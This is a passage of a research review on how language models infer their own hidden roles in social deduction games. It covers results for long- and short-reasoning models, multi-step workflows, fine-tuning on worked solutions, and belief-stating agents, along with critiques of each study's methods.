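Long-reasoning models did much better than short-reasoning models at Hidden Role Deduction. They got both answers right in between 52.0% (QwQ-32B) and 73.6% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) of cases, while no short-reasoning model exceeded 30.2%. But in Find the Spy, long reasoning did not change the gap between roles, and QwQ-32B did worse overall than GPT-4o.

The difference in task length may explain this contrast. People needed more than five minutes on average for a Hidden Role Deduction puzzle and about 30 seconds for a game of Find the Spy. Correct solutions took about 45 steps in the first task and 15 in the second. Even a model with no limit on self-doubt could stop after a few steps, before it reaches the point where its displayed role becomes impossible.

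More text doesn't guarantee a better answer. On Hidden Role Deduction, QwQ-32B averaged about 4,160 tokens (words or pieces of words) and DeepSeek-R1 about 3,090, but DeepSeek-R1 got both answers right more often, 65.4% to 52.0%. QwQ-32B also hit its length limit more often, in 14.2% of runs compared with 9.5%. If all of those unfinished runs were scored as wrong, DeepSeek-R1 still leads by about 72% to 61% among the finished runs.

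Xu and colleagues tried to test the effect of length by allowing two short-reasoning models up to 4,000 tokens.

| Model | Usual average length | Length in the test | Both right, usual | Both right, in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 433 tokens | about 1,640 | 28.8% | 31.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 456 tokens | about 1,890 | 25.2% | 27.8% |

Both models wrote about four times as much but improved by only 2.6 points, well within the margin of error of about 6. That is evidence against the idea that these models only need more room to reason. But it isn't clear what the researchers changed, because elsewhere they give the usual limit for these models as 4,096 tokens, slightly higher than the supposedly extended limit. Neither model used half the available space, as the researchers point out, so the test can't show what would happen if the models reasoned at the length of DeepSeek-R1.

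Long-reasoning models differ from other models in their training as well as in how much they write. They may have learned to test assumptions and backtrack when one fails, which would help them correct a mistaken belief about their role more than length alone would.

### What the models' reasoning looked like

To see whether right answers came from sound reasoning, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the written reasoning of four short-reasoning models. GPT-4o scored the reasoning for consistency (no internal contradictions) and completeness (systematic elimination of the alternatives). The researchers sampled 100 right and 100 wrong answers per model where enough were available.

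| Model | Consistency, right answers | Consistency, wrong answers | Completeness, right answers | Completeness, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 63% | 87% | 46% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93% | 57% | 83% | 39% |
| Phi-4 | 88% | 56% | 79% | 39% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 85% | 50% | 81% | 38% |

The low completeness scores fit the idea that models settle on an answer before ruling out the alternatives, which could include other roles for themselves. The lower consistency scores fit the Lunatic example, in which a model gave two contradictory answers.

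The grades are less independent than they appear, because the judge received the correct solution along with the reasoning. The judge may have marked reasoning down for reaching a wrong answer, which would also produce the large gap that Xu and colleagues take as a sign that it responded to the quality of the reasoning. Agreement with a second judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, doesn't rule this out if that judge also had the solution. A fairer check would hide both the solution and the model's final answer from the judge.

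The sample also mixes all kinds of wrong answers. A model that failed to identify the Criminal but knew its own role counts as wrong, just like one that trusted a false label. The audit therefore shows that wrong answers to these puzzles often come with poor reasoning, but not that poor reasoning causes models to misjudge their own roles.

### Workflows that add more steps

If brief reasoning or missing checks cause the errors, making a model work through more steps should help. Xu and colleagues tried six workflows, which are programs that call a model several times and combine its answers. In LLM-Debate, copies of the model respond to one another's answers, while in Self-Refine the model criticises and revises its own answer. The other four use automated methods to choose the steps.

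| Workflow around GPT-4o-mini | Both answers right | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | – |
| Self-Refine | 30.4% | +4.0 |
| LLM-Debate | 31.2% | +4.8 |
| ADAS | 31.8% | +5.4 |
| AFlow | 33.0% | +6.6 |
| MaAS | 34.2% | +7.8 |
| DyFlow | 34.8% | +8.4 |

All six scores rose, but the margin of error on each change was nearly 6 points. Testing six methods also makes a chance gain more likely. After the researchers corrected for this, only DyFlow's gain remained statistically significant, and MaAS's was borderline.

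DyFlow, ADAS and AFlow also used the stronger GPT-4o to design or improve the steps, so some of their gains may come from GPT-4o. The "both answers right" score can also rise because a model finds the Criminal more often in cases where it already identified its own role correctly, so these scores don't show whether GPT-4o-mini became better at rejecting a false label.

DeepSeek-R1's self-role accuracy was 75.2% without a workflow and between 73.8% and 76.4% with the four automated methods, which is no detectable change. Xu and colleagues suggest that the extra steps add little to a model that already reasons well. However, DeepSeek-R1 recognised that it was a Rumormonger in only about half of the cases where it had that role, and generic planning and checking did not fix those errors.

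### Fine-tuning on worked solutions

Fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, could teach a model a procedure that extra prompts don't. The program that generates the puzzles also produces a full chain of deductions for each solution. Xu and colleagues turned these chains into ordinary language and trained Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4 on 2,000 of them. In a separate version, they trained the models on 1,100 pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

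| Model and training | Criminal right | Own role right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 41.2% | 32.4% | 15.4% |
| Worked solutions | 45.2% | 38.6% | 26.0% |
| Preference pairs | 43.6% | 35.2% | 22.4% |
| Phi-4, before | 45.6% | 39.8% | 20.4% |
| Worked solutions | 52.6% | 45.4% | 31.0% |
| Preference pairs | 52.2% | 42.6% | 27.2% |

Training on worked solutions clearly improved the share with both answers right, by 10.6 points for each model. Self-role accuracy rose by only 6.2 and 5.6 points, close to the margin of error of about 6.

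The larger gain came mostly from getting both answers right in the same case. Llama-3.1-8B got at least one answer right in 58.2% of cases before training and 57.8% after, while Phi-4 went from 65.0% to 67.0%. The models therefore got both answers wrong about as often as before, but less often got only one right. Training may have taught them to connect their conclusions about the Criminal with their conclusions about themselves, a check that seemed to be missing in the Lunatic example.

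These averages can't show whether the models improved on override cases. Even after training, both scored below the 50% self-role accuracy they could have achieved by repeating the displayed role. Their entire gain could have come from hedging less when that role was true. Separate scores for the trained models as Rumormonger and Lunatic would settle the question.

The training may also have helped when no role was displayed. Without further training, the models that had learned from worked solutions improved by 5.8 and 6.4 points on Find the Spy. Xu and colleagues call this result borderline. The scores also combine games in which player 1 was undercover with the more common games in which it was a civilian.

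### Making an agent state its beliefs

Another approach is to have an agent write down what it believes about the players before it acts. If agents fail because they never consider what their own role is, prompting them to consider it should help.

*MAgIC* (2023) does this with what it calls a probabilistic graphical model, a standard way of drawing uncertain quantities and the links between them. In a game between A, B and C, agent B goes through these steps before each move:

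1. It reads the clues so far.
2. It answers three separate prompts about the state of the game, one from A's position, one from its own and one from C's.
3. It receives its three assessments along with the clues and chooses what to say or how to vote.

In the study's example, B has the word "cup" and concludes that C is the undercover player, whose word is "mug". B then says "It is deep", because depth suits a cup better than a mug.

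Looking at the game from A's position could help B notice that its own clue is the odd one, but the method doesn't guarantee this. The language model writes all three assessments, in words as well as numbers, and no separate calculation applies Bayes' rule to them. An assumption that B is a civilian can therefore appear in all three.

The method improved the study's seven ability scores by an average of 37%. The scores include cooperation in a cost-sharing game and rationality in the prisoner's dilemma, so the average doesn't measure how much agents improved at identifying their own roles.

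The intention step in *Inferring Latent Intentions* (2026) addresses the agent's own role more directly. Before giving a clue, the agent judges the other players' identities and then its own, using the majority test described earlier. If it decides it is a civilian, it describes its word plainly. If it decides it is undercover, it looks for a true description that resembles the others' clues. It repeats the assessment before voting, after it has heard everyone.

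The published game with "Earl Grey tea" and "Ceylon tea" shows the step, but only for civilians. Player 1 had no clues and said it couldn't tell. Player 2 was still unsure after one matching clue. Player 3 concluded after two that it was not the spy, and players 4 and 5 said they probably weren't. All five were right, and player 3's confidence was reasonable, because with the illustrative probabilities used earlier, two well-fitting clues in a six-player game reduce the chance of being undercover to about 5%.

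Player 6, the real undercover player, was a basic agent without the intention step, so it recorded no conclusion about itself. The other five agents correctly concluded that they were civilians, but an agent that always assumed this would have reached the same conclusion. The example therefore doesn't show whether the intention step helps an undercover player abandon that assumption.

A third version of the agent adds a theorem prover, a program that checks logical deductions. The language model turns another player's clues into general rules, such as "tea infused with bergamot is probably Earl Grey." It then translates the clues and rules into formal logic, and the prover checks whether they lead to the agent's own word. The agent also guesses the opposing word and can revise the guess after a vote. The prover's result and the guess each give the agent something definite to compare with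 its own word, although the language model still writes the rules and may get them wrong.

In a tournament with four models, the basic agents won 9.6% of their games as the undercover player, agents with the intention step won 13.8%, and agents with the prover won 17.1%. The design implies 240 games for each kind of agent, so the wins number 23, 33 and 41. The difference between 23 and 33 wins could easily be due to chance.

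The three kinds of agent also faced different opponents, because each played as the undercover against civilians of the other two kinds. The basic agents therefore always faced civilians with an intention step, while agents with the prover never faced civilians with a prover. This gives the more elaborate agents an advantage unrelated to how well they know their own role.

The study also introduces an attributional score, which it uses as a measure of how well agents infer intentions. For a single clue, it is roughly:

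(similarity to the civilians' word ÷ similarity to the undercover's word) × average similarity to the other players' clues

An undercover player scores high when its clues resemble the civilians' clues. This is a sensible measure of disguise, but an agent could score high by imitating earlier clues without realising that it was undercover. It would be better to measure self-role accuracy directly, by comparing the identities that agents write down during the intention step with their true roles, separately for civilians and undercover players.

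### Winning more often in both roles

In *SOM*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) have an agent build an explicit model of how its opponents make decisions. In Undercover, their agent won more often than agents using four other reasoning methods, both as a civilian and as the undercover player. It did so against opponents with no special reasoning method and against a mixed group.

An agent that became better at identifying its own role could produce this result, since it would know when to be clear and when to hide. But better predictions of the other players' votes could also help it win more often in both roles. Cao and colleagues say their method captures how players' statements depend on their hidden roles. However, their tests of each component can't show what produced the wins in Undercover, because they used a number-guessing game in which players try to come closest to 80% of the average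 choice and have no hidden roles.

Lyu and colleagues' training method, GIFT, raises a similar problem because it rewards winning. A model could improve in both roles by learning to give clues that suit either word, without getting any better at recognising its own role.
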